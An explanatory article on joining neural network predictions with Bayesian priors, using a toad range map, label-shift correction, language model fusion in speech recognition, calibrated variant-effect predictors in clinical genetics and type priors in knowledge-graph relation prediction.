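# Combining neural network predictions with Bayesian priors from knowledge sources

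## What the two kinds of prediction are and how Bayes' rule joins them

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples. Given a new photograph, it assigns a probability to each answer on its list, based only on the pixels and what it learned in training. Researchers call this prediction bottom-up because it starts from the observed data. A top-down prediction comes from general knowledge, before or apart from the observed data. For example, zoologists know roughly where each animal lives, and doctors know which diseases are rare. Knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as subject, relation and object, hold huge numbers of such facts in a form that a program can use. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, specifies how to combine bottom-up and top-down predictions.

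The European toad and the spiny toad look much alike but tend to live in different parts of Europe. *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona, 2019) uses the pair to show what a map can add to an image classifier. Suppose somebody photographs a toad by a pond, and the classifier returns 0.7 for European and 0.3 for spiny. A range map that gives each species a probability at each point has 0.1 for the European toad at that pond and 0.9 for the spiny. These figures are only illustrative, but they show two predictions that disagree and need to be combined to decide which toad is more likely.

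The map's 0.1 and 0.9 are the prior, the probability of each answer before considering the present evidence. A prior may still rest on plenty of data, here years of toad sightings. It is called a prior because it is "in place prior to taking the new evidence into account", as the philosopher Elliott Sober explains, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes' Theorem*. The likelihood is how probable the observed evidence would be if a given answer were true, for example how often a photograph of a spiny toad would look like this one. The posterior is the probability of each answer after Bayes' rule has combined the prior with the evidence.

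The likelihood and the posterior are easy to confuse, and they can differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in 2000. About 57% of the people who died that year were 75 or older (the likelihood), but only about 8% of people that age died (the posterior).

### The rule in probability form and in odds form

Write H for an answer and E for the evidence. Then

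P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left side of Bayes' rule is the posterior. The right side contains the likelihood, the prior and P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. With two rival answers, P(E) is P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H), and it serves only to make the posteriors add up to one.

Odds make the sums easier. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so 0.7 against 0.3 is 7:3. In this form P(E) cancels:

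posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) divided by P(E | not H), or how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

A classifier's output is already a posterior, because it is the probability of the species given the picture. It includes the training prior, which is the mix of species in the training set. If that set held as many European toads as spiny ones, the prior odds are 1:1 and the output odds equal the likelihood ratio. If the set was unbalanced, the output odds need to be corrected first. With balanced training, the photograph therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 7:3 in favor of the European toad.

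Multiplying the prior odds of 1:9 by the evidence of 7:3 gives odds of 7:27 for the European toad, which is a probability of 7/34, or about 0.21. The probability form gives the same result: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the European toad, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the spiny toad, and 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) ≈ 0.21. The photograph raises the European toad's probability from 0.10 to 0.21, but the animal is still probably a spiny toad.

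The network's output would have to reach 0.9 to make the two species equally likely. An output of 0.99 gives a posterior of about 0.92. At a pond where both species are equally common, the map has no effect and the posterior is the network's 0.7. A prior of exactly zero rules a species out however clear the photograph is. With thousands of species, we still multiply the two lists entry by entry, then divide each product by their total.

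### What the multiplication takes for granted

Mac Aodha and colleagues derive the product from Bayes' rule, and the derivation shows where it could go wrong. Let y be the species, I the image and x the place and time. Bayes' rule makes P(y | I, x) proportional to P(I, x | y) × P(y). The next step splits P(I, x | y) into P(I | y) × P(x | y), and this split needs an assumption. Applying Bayes' rule again to each factor gives

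P(y | I, x) ∝ P(y | I) × P(y | x) / P(y)

Mac Aodha and colleagues take P(y) to be the same for every species, so it disappears, and what remains is classifier times map.

The split assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is known, one source's signal gives no further information about the other's. If you know the animal is a spiny toad, for example, the photograph should hold no further clue to where it was taken. This is rarely quite true, because the background of a real photograph can also hint at the location. Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge this but assume the factorization anyway.

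The risk is double counting, which means treating the same information as two independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the classifier favours the spiny toad by 3:1 purely because of dry scrub behind the animal, and the scrub adds nothing to what the map already contains. The right odds are then the map's 9:1, a probability of 0.90. Multiplying the two odds gives 27:1, or 0.96. The spiny toad still ranks first, but the confidence is too high, and when the map and the scrub both favour the wrong toad, the error is harder to undo. Rules other than multiplication exist partly for this reason.

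The arithmetic also requires the network to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a classifier with a confidence of 0.7 in each of ten cases, which is perfectly calibrated on them if it gets seven right.

A poorly calibrated network can still pick the likelier toad, but its output must be well calibrated to be combined correctly with a prior. Suppose the network outputs 0.99 for the European toad in cases where it is right nine times in ten. At the pond, odds of 99:1 produce a posterior of 0.92, when the correct odds of 9:1 would have made the two species equally likely. Underconfidence has the opposite effect and gives the map too much weight. If the network outputs 0.7 where 0.9 would be accurate, the posterior is 0.21 when it should be 0.5.

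Earlier studies mostly found image networks overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found newer ones underconfident on images similar to their training data. ConvNeXt, a newer network, classified 86.2% of images correctly on the standard ImageNet benchmark, with an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy. An older Vision Transformer classified only 81.8% correctly, but its gap was smaller, at 0.038. So the more accurate network isn't necessarily the better one to combine with a prior. A simple rescaling of the outputs reduced ConvNeXt's gap to 0.016, but on heavily corrupted images it made another network, EVA, worse calibrated.

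Lane notes that the most common calibration tests look only at the top answer. A prior multiplies every entry and is useful precisely when it lifts the second or third answer above the first, so the whole list of probabilities should be right, which is a stricter standard than those tests apply.

### Four places where knowledge can enter

Multiplying finished predictions is only one way to give a network outside knowledge. Cui, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-augmented Deep Learning and Its Applications*, sort the methods into four levels. The toads can illustrate all of them:

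| Level | What the knowledge changes | With the toads | When a better map arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The training examples | Add artificial examples that pair each toad with plausible places | Make new examples and retrain |
| Architecture | The structure of the network | Build the map into a layer | Rebuild the layer and usually retrain |
| Training | The quantity that training minimizes | Penalize species that don't live at the place | Retrain with the new penalty |
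| Decision | The finished prediction | Multiply the output by the map's probabilities | Swap the map |

Artificial data help when real examples are scarce, and building knowledge into the architecture works well when the network must obey it strictly. Knowledge is most often added through training. In one experiment that Cui and colleagues describe, a network learned to track a falling object in video without labels. Training penalized any sequence of heights that did not fit the parabola expected under gravity.

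Feature-level integration is a useful shorthand for the first three levels, since in all three the knowledge goes into the model's inputs, internal features or training. Decision-level integration is also called late fusion. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same four levels under different names: training data, hypothesis set, learning algorithm and final hypothesis. Its example for the final hypothesis is a check that discards predictions that conflict with known constraints, or flags them as suspicious. Bayes' rule is gentler, since it only lowers the European toad's probability to 0.21, and a clearer photograph could raise it again.

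The decision level is the main subject here, mostly because different people can build the prior and the network separately. Cui and colleagues point out that any prior model can then work with any deep model. For the toads this is a large practical advantage, because photographs with no recorded location can still train the classifier, and sightings with no photograph can still improve the map. A network that learns from image and location jointly can't use sightings without photographs, and it needs retraining whenever new location data come in. If a test photograph lacks a location, late fusion uses a uniform prior, which leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged. Each prediction is also easy to trace, because the 0.7, the 0.1 and the 0.21 can all be inspected.

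The drawback is that the network itself learns nothing from the knowledge. If its features can't separate the toads, the multiplication doesn't change that. Late fusion was also uncommon when Cui and colleagues wrote their overview, which lists four works at the decision level and more than twenty at the training level.

Most of the early work also put prior knowledge inside the network. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system that translates hand-written rules into units and connection weights, then refines them through ordinary training. KBANN learned to spot promoters, the short DNA sequences that precede genes. The starting rules recognized none of the 53 promoters in the data, but the trained network beat six methods that learned from examples alone. *A Bayesian Framework to Integrate Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Tchoumatchenko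 and Ganascia, 1994) proposes treating the symbolic constraints in such hybrids as Bayesian priors. *Bayesian applications of belief networks and multilayer perceptrons for ovarian tumor classification* (Antal, Fannes and colleagues, 2003) describes a hybrid that encodes medical knowledge in a belief network (a graph of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others) and turns it into a prior over a neural network's weights. On data from 300 patients, the hybrid did better than either part alone. The method in the toad example came later. According to Mac Aodha and colleagues, Thomas Berg and colleagues combined a prior over place and season with an image classifier for birds in 2014.

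### Accuracy, data efficiency and robustness

Advocates claim that adding knowledge to a network makes its answers correct more often, reduces the training data it needs, and makes its behaviour steadier when something is wrong. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Accuracy is the easiest to test, by running the same network on the same cases with and without the prior and counting the correct answers. *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (2023) reports this difference for 282,974 photographs of 39,444 species, with a classifier that saw no geographical information in training. In Mac Aodha and colleagues' experiments, a prior based on place, date and photographer habits raised accuracy from 60.2% to 72.7% on validation photographs covering 8,142 species. In the same experiments, a location prior raised accuracy only from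 50.2% to 50.7% on 100 everyday categories such as "band" and "ipod". This small gain is reassuring because location carries little information about iPods, so a large gain would have suggested that something other than geography was raising accuracy.

The gain in the species result may partly reflect where people take pictures. The sightings used for the prior come from volunteers, who favour some places over others, and Mac Aodha and colleagues expect the test photographs to share that bias. The gain could therefore be smaller in a survey of places that volunteers seldom visit.

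A learning curve measures data efficiency by plotting error against training set size, with and without the knowledge. Towell and Shavlik compared KBANN this way with a standard network that used the same learning algorithm. On small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower. On the promoter task, it needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its error on the full 80, while the standard network needed more than 50. The advantage shrank with more data, and in a second DNA task KBANN ended two points worse than the standard network on the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suspected that the rules were by then limiting the network. For late fusion, the data used to learn the prior also counts, because a prior learned from millions of sightings reduces the need for labelled photographs but itself requires a lot of data.

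A prior makes a system more robust to bad input, such as blurred photographs, if accuracy falls less with the prior than without it as the images get worse. Robustness to bad knowledge can be tested by damaging the knowledge on purpose. When Towell and Shavlik added irrelevant conditions to the promoter rules, one for every two originals, KBANN still beat the standard network. It did worse than the standard network when they reversed 30% of the conditions. But KBANN was trained after the rules were inserted, so training could repair some of the errors. In late fusion no training follows the multiplication, so errors in the map remain until somebody replaces it.

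## Turning a network's output into evidence

The toad classifier was easy to combine with the range map because it had learned from equal numbers of both species. Collections of photographs are rarely that even. Suppose 80% of the training photographs showed European toads, and the classifier again returns 0.7 for the European toad. The new photograph is evidence for the spiny toad, because a classifier that had learned only the species mix would return 0.8 for every photograph, and something in this photograph lowered that figure.

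### Dividing out the training prior

Training rewards a network for giving high probability to the correct label, and the network scores best on average when its outputs match the true frequencies. If 70 of every 100 training photographs that look like this one show European toads, the best output is 0.7. That share depends on how much the two species resemble each other and on how many photographs of each the training set contains, so the output reflects the training prior.

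*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a medical example. Researchers who study a disease often recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so a classifier trained on their data has a disease rate of 50% built in. In a clinic where 1% of visitors have the disease, an output of 0.9 should be about 0.08.

The correction follows from applying Bayes' rule twice. Write p_t for probabilities in the training set, p for probabilities where the classifier is now in use, y for the class and x for the image:

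p_t(x | y) = p_t(y | x) × p_t(x) / p_t(y)

p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y)

Now assume that European toads look the same in both places, and spiny toads too, so that only their numbers differ. The two left sides are then equal. Setting the right sides equal and dropping the factors that don't depend on the class gives

p(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) × p(y) / p_t(y)

We divide each output by that class's training frequency, multiply by the new prior, and rescale the results to add up to one. The first step is the same division by P(y) that dropped out of the map formula in the previous section.

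With logarithms the correction becomes addition and subtraction. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and for two classes

corrected logit = output logit − log(training odds) + log(new prior odds)

With more than two classes, we add log p(y) − log p_t(y) to each class's raw score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

For the toads, the output odds are 7:3, or 2.33, and the training odds are 80:20, or 4. Dividing gives evidence odds of 0.58, which is below one and so favours the spiny toad. In logits this is 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54. The final answer depends on the prior that goes in next:

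| New prior, European to spiny | Probability of European toad, corrected | Same, without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 80:20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10:90, as at the pond | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The 80:20 row shows double counting most clearly. European toads are common, and the uncorrected sum counts that fact once through the training set and again through the prior, which raises 0.70 to 0.90. A knowledge source that only repeats the training frequencies adds no information, because the network's output already includes them. The same double counting can occur wherever a network's scores are used as likelihoods, as relation scores are in some knowledge-graph methods.

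The correction improves accuracy more when the class mix in use is further from the mix in training. Saerens and colleagues trained a small network on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes, then tested it on other mixes. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, correcting the outputs with the true class frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When it made up 40%, the gain was 0.2 percentage points.

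### Calibrating before adding the prior

The division works only if the outputs are accurate probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration could get worse even as networks made fewer classification errors, and that the simplest remedy, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, chosen on labelled examples held back from training. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The order of the answers stays the same, so the method can't reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

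That guarantee covers the network alone. Once a prior is added, the temperature can change which answer wins, because T scales the evidence but not the prior. The overconfident network in the previous section, which returned 0.99 where 0.9 was accurate, had a logit of 4.60, more than twice the 2.20 that would have cancelled the map's 9:1 odds. A temperature of 2.09 brings the logit back to 2.20. With worse overconfidence, the prior hardly matters. An output of 0.9999 has a logit of 9.2, and only a map with odds of about 10,000:1 could offset it.

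A single temperature can't correct every calibration error. Platt scaling, used for two classes, also adds an offset to the logit, and vector scaling gives each class its own scale and offset. Fitting these extra parameters requires more held-out data, and they can overfit it.

The offsets matter more here than for a classifier used on its own. Dividing by the training frequencies removes the training prior only if the network's average output matches those frequencies. A network trained on 80% European toads, for example, should give that species an average probability of 0.8 on similar data. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling doesn't ensure this. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average prediction still differed systematically from the true class proportions after scaling.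 The paper corrects this by fitting class offsets along with the temperature. The safe order is to calibrate on data with the training class proportions, divide by those proportions, and then multiply by the new prior.

Calibration on clean data doesn't carry over well to degraded data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that, after temperature scaling, calibration error rose under distribution shift for every model it tested. Networks generally tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data. This is a problem for late fusion because the map should count most when a photograph is blurred, but an overconfident output leaves the map with too little weight.

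### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

Sometimes no knowledge source gives the new class frequencies, but there is a large batch of unlabelled cases. Saerens and colleagues showed how to estimate the frequencies from the classifier's own outputs, with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Take the training frequencies as the first guess.
2. Correct every output in the batch, using the current guess as the new prior.
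3. Average the corrected outputs, take the average as the next guess, and go back to step 2 until the guess stops moving.

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of European toads and other toads returns 0.9 for the European toad on 200 photographs from a new region and 0.2 on another 800. The average output, 0.34, overestimates the share of European toads in the photographs because every output still reflects the even training mix. Correcting the outputs with 0.34 as the prior lowers the average to 0.26. Correcting the original outputs again with 0.26 lowers it to 0.21, and further rounds settle at 0.17. The photographs that started at 0.9 are then at 0.64.

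On three medical data sets, Saerens and colleagues trained networks on 50 cases of each class and tested them on data where one class made up 20% of cases. For diabetes, EM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, and knowing the true class frequencies would have given 78.3%. For liver disorders, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 75.7%. For breast cancer, where the network was already 91.3% accurate, it rose by 0.7 points. An older method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for another, and solves for the class frequencies that would explain the classifier's decisions on the new batch. Its frequency estimates were mostly worse than EM's, although accuracy was usually about the same. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts both approaches as state of the art among methods that leave the classifier unchanged.

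EM needs a reasonably accurate classifier, and later work rarely mentions this condition, according to the same 2026 paper. On the artificial data, the estimates were biased towards the even training mix, so a true share of 10% was estimated as 14.7%. With a true share of 20%, cutting the training set from 1,000 cases to 100 raised the estimate from 22.0% to 24.9%, while the size of the unlabelled batch made little difference. Calibrating the classifier's outputs first helps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) recounts that EM with bias-corrected calibration beat two methods that retrain the classifier for the new mix.

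Correcting can also lower accuracy slightly when the class mix hasn't changed. With an even test mix, EM reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore suggest first testing whether the new frequencies fit the batch significantly better than the old ones. In their experiment, the test was significant in all ten runs whenever the mix had changed, and in none when it hadn't.

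The assumption most likely to fail is that only the class frequencies have changed. If the training photographs show breeding adults in spring and the new batch shows young toads in autumn, each species will look different, so EM will estimate the mix of species incorrectly. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) loosens the assumption by letting the class frequencies depend on some of the observed features, such as the season, and fits that dependence with a version of EM.

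EM produces one mix for the whole batch, whereas a range map gives each photograph its own prior, but the two can be combined. Saerens and colleagues note that outside knowledge can supply EM's first guess, though this only changes where the search begins. A method by Sulc and Matas, described in the 2021 guide, gives knowledge a lasting influence by putting a prior on the mix itself, which makes some mixes more probable than others from the start.

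### Speech recognition: subtracting the internal language model

Speech engineers have divided out training priors for decades. A recogniser looks for the most probable word sequence W given the sound X, which by Bayes' rule is the one that maximises P(X | W) × P(W). The prior P(W) comes from a language model, which can learn from text that has no matching audio. In older "hybrid" recognisers, a network classified short slices of audio into speech sounds, and engineers divided its outputs by how often each sound occurred in the training data. They called the result a scaled likelihood because it is the likelihood multiplied by a factor that is the same for every candidate sound.

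Newer end-to-end recognisers go straight from audio to text. They learn from transcribed speech, so they also absorb the word patterns of the transcripts, and engineers call this absorbed knowledge the internal language model. The usual way to add an external language model is shallow fusion, which picks the W with the highest

log P(W | X) + λ log P_ext(W)

where λ is a weight tuned on held-back data. *Internal Language Model Estimation based Adaptive Language Model Fusion for Domain Adaptation* (2022) observes that this conflicts with Bayes' rule as hybrid systems used it, since P(W | X) is a posterior already. *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2023) splits the recogniser's score into an acoustic part and an internal language model, and shows that shallow fusion leaves the internal model in the sum with a weight nobody can tune. It is the toads' 0.90 again, with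 sentences in place of species.

The correction subtracts the internal model, with a weight μ of its own:

log P(W | X) − μ log P_int(W) + λ log P_ext(W)

P_int is hard to obtain. The density ratio method trains a separate language model on the recogniser's training transcripts and subtracts its scores. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2020) instead computes P_int from the recogniser itself, without extra training, by setting the acoustic signal inside the network to zero and recording which word pieces it then predicts.

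They tested all three methods on recognisers that had learned from 30,000 hours of voice searches, dictation, commands and conversations at Microsoft. Audiobooks served as unfamiliar material, with an external model trained mainly on book text. The table gives word error rates, meaning wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken, for a recogniser of the transducer type:

| Test material | No external model | Shallow fusion | Density ratio | Internal model estimation |
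|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear speech | 8.97 | 7.53 | 6.74 | 6.36 |
| Audiobooks, harder speech | 20.23 | 18.88 | 18.07 | 17.01 |
| Dictation, familiar style | 16.16 | 15.77 | 15.64 | 14.70 |
| Meetings, familiar style | 20.64 | 20.47 | 20.60 | 19.97 |

On dictation, adding the external model without subtraction (shallow fusion) reduced error by only 0.39 points, and estimating and subtracting the internal model reduced it by another 1.07. The tuned weights suggest that subtraction helped by letting the external model count for more. The best λ for dictation was 0.03 under shallow fusion, so the external model hardly counted, and 0.26 with subtraction. Subtraction mattered less for an attention-based encoder-decoder, a different type of recogniser. Its error on clear audiobooks fell from 8.61% to 5.33% with shallow fusion and to 4.87% with subtraction.

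Strict use of Bayes' rule would set both weights to 1, but the values found by trial and error on clear audiobooks were 0.30 and 0.14, so only the formula's structure comes from Bayes' rule. The estimate of the internal model also predicted text poorly. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely choices for the next word piece, was 99.4, compared with 30.1 for the separate model that the density ratio method subtracts. Subtracting the internal model estimate still gave lower error rates, presumably because the aim is to remove what this recogniser learned about text, not to model its transcripts as well as possible.

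In *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition*, Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022) argue that subtracting the internal score complicates recognition and that the estimate of that score may be inaccurate. They train a single model to predict the difference between the external and internal scores, and report that it did better than subtraction in most of their tests.

Large language models make much stronger priors, but they are slow, and they split words into different pieces than the recogniser does. *Delayed Fusion* (2025) waits until a candidate word is complete, then splits it again the language model's way before adding the language model's score. This gave significantly lower error rates than the common shortcut of reranking a finished list of transcripts with the language model.

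Feature-level integration, the rival approach, feeds the audio into the language model itself. *LLMs and Speech* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with shallow fusion, using the same 25,000 hours of training speech and the same Qwen2 language models for both. With the 7-billion-parameter model, shallow fusion had a word error rate of 5.73% on familiar material, while the integrated model had 6.13%, or 6.05% when it also used scores from an ordinary recogniser. Shallow fusion with a language model of only half a billion parameters had 5.84%, still lower than the largest integrated model.

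On a more varied public benchmark, the integrated model had the lower average error, with most of its advantage on unfamiliar kinds of speech. Meng and colleagues found subtracting the internal language model most useful on such speech, but the fusion formula of Schmitt and colleagues does not include this step. It is unclear whether adding it would close the gap, because their recogniser predicts the label for each slice of audio without conditioning on the other labels and so probably has less of an internal language model to remove.

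### Genetics: from a predictor's score to the odds of disease

Official guidance in clinical genetics now uses the same arithmetic. A missense variant is a change in DNA that swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. Most are harmless (benign), but some cause disease (pathogenic). Laboratories decide which by combining evidence such as family histories, experiments on the protein and scores from computer predictors. The ACMG/AMP guidelines, from two American professional bodies, grade evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. The 2015 version allowed predictors to count only as supporting evidence.

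In 2018 Sean Tavtigian and colleagues gave each grade of evidence a likelihood ratio, assuming a prior probability of 10%. Laner (2026) lists the ratios as 2.08, 4.33, 18.7 and 350 to 1. Each is the square of the one before, so taking logarithms to base 2.08 turns them into 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. Laboratories can then add the points, as *The PS4-likelihood ratio calculator* explains. Six points make a variant "likely pathogenic". By Bayes' rule, six points correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 81, which multiplied by prior odds of 1:9 gives posterior odds of 9:1, or a probability of 0.90.

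Predictors don't output likelihood ratios, though. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) worked out how to convert predictors' scores into them. They took 11,834 variants with known labels from ClinVar, a public database, and compared the densities of pathogenic and benign variants within a narrow window that they moved along the range of scores. ClinVar contains a larger share of pathogenic variants than the population does, so the raw proportions in each window would have reflected ClinVar's mix. They reweighted the benign variants to correct for this, which is the same as the training-prior correction.

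They also replaced the 10% prior. By estimating how many rare variants in a large population database resemble known pathogenic ones, they arrived at 4.41%. With a lower prior, evidence has to be stronger to reach the same posterior, so all the required ratios went up:

| Grade | Points | Likelihood ratio at a 10% prior | Likelihood ratio at a 4.41% prior | Posterior from this evidence alone, at 4.41% |
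|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 2.406 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 5.790 | 0.21 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 33.53 | 0.61 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 1,124 | 0.98 |

Even a predictor score that counts as strong evidence leaves a 39% chance that the variant is benign. The grade names also don't show which prior was used. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* calibrates a newer predictor with the 10% prior, under which a likelihood ratio of 18.7 is enough to count as strong evidence.

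The appropriate prior depends on why a patient is being tested. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* uses 10% for finding the cause of a patient's symptoms and 1% for screening people without symptoms. Very strong evidence then requires a ratio of 351 with the 10% prior and 8,511 with the 1% prior.

Calibration showed that the cut-offs recommended by the predictors' developers were badly wrong. Users of CADD, a popular tool, commonly treated a score of 20 as a sign of damage. Pejaver and colleagues found that a score of 20 has a likelihood ratio of 0.157, which is moderate evidence that the variant is benign. At that cut-off, CADD flagged 65.1% of the rare variants in the population database, where only about 4% should be pathogenic. But four of the thirteen tools could provide strong evidence of pathogenicity at high enough scores.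 For example, a REVEL score counts as supporting evidence from 0.644, moderate from 0.773 and strong from 0.932.

Some geneticists worried that too many variants would meet the new thresholds for strong evidence. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked this in the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one such variant per person.

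Newer predictors also needed calibration. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) calibrated AlphaMissense in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*. AlphaMissense's developers call a variant likely pathogenic from a score of 0.564, but in the calibration that score was not evidence for or against pathogenicity. Supporting evidence of pathogenicity starts at 0.792 and strong evidence at 0.990. AlphaMissense and two other recent tools offered at best modest improvements over the four older tools.

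Using a single conversion for all genes is a compromise. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* found that in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, AlphaMissense scores of 0.75 and above, taken together, have a likelihood ratio of about 7, although a score of 0.75 provides no evidence on the genome-wide scale. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, estimated separate priors for 648 genes, ranging from almost zero to 32.2%, with a median of 5%. In the cancer gene MSH2, calibrating REVEL on the gene's own variants produced evidence in the right direction for 93% of the known variants, compared with 53% for genome-wide calibration.

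MSH2 is a favourable example of gene-specific calibration. With REVEL, this calibration matched the expected likelihood ratios better in 65 of 101 genes and tied in 10. Its advantage with AlphaMissense wasn't statistically significant. Only 132 genes had enough known variants for the method to work with at least one predictor. For another 2,637 genes, Chen and colleagues pooled variants from protein regions with similar score patterns. As a result, the share of variants that received any evidence rose from 68% to 74%.

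Adding points assumes that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, but here they often overlap. A predictor may already use the fact that a variant sits in a critical part of the protein, which the guidelines count as separate evidence. Pejaver and colleagues therefore cap the two together at strong, or four points. They also recommend predictors that don't directly use a variant's rarity in the population, which the guidelines count separately too. Laboratories should choose one predictor before seeing any results. Picking the strongest score afterwards would overstate the evidence, as would counting agreement between predictors as extra support, because their outputs are correlated. For the calibration, Pejaver and colleagues removed variants used to train the predictors, where those lists were available, because testing a predictor on its training data overstates its accuracy.

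The next version of the guidelines uses Bayesian points throughout. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues asked laboratories to classify 30 variants under the draft rules. For 28 of them, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, on the benign side or uncertain. ClinGen, which runs the pilot's online calculator, labels the rules as a draft and the calculator as not for clinical use.

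*OtoVCE*, a system for variants linked to hereditary hearing loss, uses the same sum to combine evidence graded by a language model with evidence from fixed rules, starting from a prior of 10%. It skips the language model when the posterior from the rules alone is at least 0.99 or at most 0.10. It also assumes conditional independence, and relies on the cap on computational evidence to limit the effect of errors that predictors share.

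## Priors from the types in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph records each entity's type, so it can provide a separate prior for each question, unlike a genetics laboratory that starts every variant at 10%. For example, place of birth links a person to a location. If the graph lists Helen Mirren as a person and Chiswick as a location, a program can keep that relation as a possibility and already discount most others.

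*Type-augmented Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (Cui, Ji and colleagues, AAAI 2021) turned this idea into a method called TaRP, which predicts the relation between two given entities. For example, the correct answer to the query (Helen Mirren, ?, Chiswick) is place_of_birth. A neural model trained on the other triples in the graph supplies the bottom-up evidence, and the types alone supply the top-down prediction. TaRP belongs at the decision level in the overview, also led by Zijun Cui, that sorts knowledge integration into four levels.

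### From types to a posterior

Types usually form hierarchies. Helen Mirren, for example, has the types person/actor, person/award_winner and person. TaRP gives more weight to specific types than to general ones, on the hypothesis that specific types are more helpful. In a two-level hierarchy, the general type gets 0.27 and the specific type gets 0.73. These are the values of a softmax over the level numbers 1 and 2, since e² / (e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.73. A type alone in its hierarchy gets 1. Person appears in all three of Mirren's hierarchies, so it has three possible weights (0.27, 0.27 and 1), and TaRP uses the lowest. Actor and award_winner get 0.73 each.

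Relations have types too, one set for the entity in front (the head) and one for the entity behind (the tail). TaRP computes a similarity score s(h, r) from how well the head entity's types match the relation's head types, and a score s(t, r) for the tail. The prior is the product of the two, divided by the total over all relations:

P(r | types) = s(h, r) × s(t, r) / Σ s(h, r′) × s(t, r′)

Because the scores multiply, a relation has to fit on both sides.

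The evidence comes from an embedding model, which learns a list of numbers for every entity and relation. In RotatE, one such model, each relation is a rotation that should carry the head's numbers onto the tail's. The remaining distance measures how badly the triple fits. TaRP uses the exponential of the model's score as the likelihood, which for RotatE means exp(−distance), and multiplies it by the prior:

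P(r | h, t, types) ∝ exp(−distance) × P(r | types)

The table uses illustrative distances and a simplified measure of similarity, the total weight of the shared types. TaRP's own measure is based on the correlation between the type sets.

| Relation | Types it joins | s(h, r) | s(t, r) | Prior | Distance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| place_of_birth | person, location | 0.27 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
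| place_lived | person, location | 0.27 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.12 |
| contained_by | location, location | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| award_nomination | award_winner, award category | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The distances alone would rank contained_by first for Helen Mirren and Chiswick. The types rule it out, because contained_by links two places and Mirren is a person. Birth and residence both link a person to a place, so the types can't separate them, and the choice between those two depends on the distances.

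### How much the prior added

A relation predictor ranks all the relations for each test triple, and Hits@1 is the percentage of test triples for which the correct relation comes first. On FB15K, a benchmark taken from the public database Freebase, RotatE alone had a Hits@1 of 80.2. Multiplying its predictions by the type prior raised this to 92.9, removing nearly two-thirds of its errors.

Cui and colleagues also tested TransE and QuatE, two other embedding models, and a feature-level alternative that adds the types to the training data as extra triples, such as (Helen Mirren, type, actor). The figures are Hits@1:

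| Benchmark | Model | Alone | Type triples added to training | Multiplied by the type prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K | TransE | 76.5 | 79.4 | 88.9 |
| FB15K | RotatE | 80.2 | 73.6 | 92.9 |
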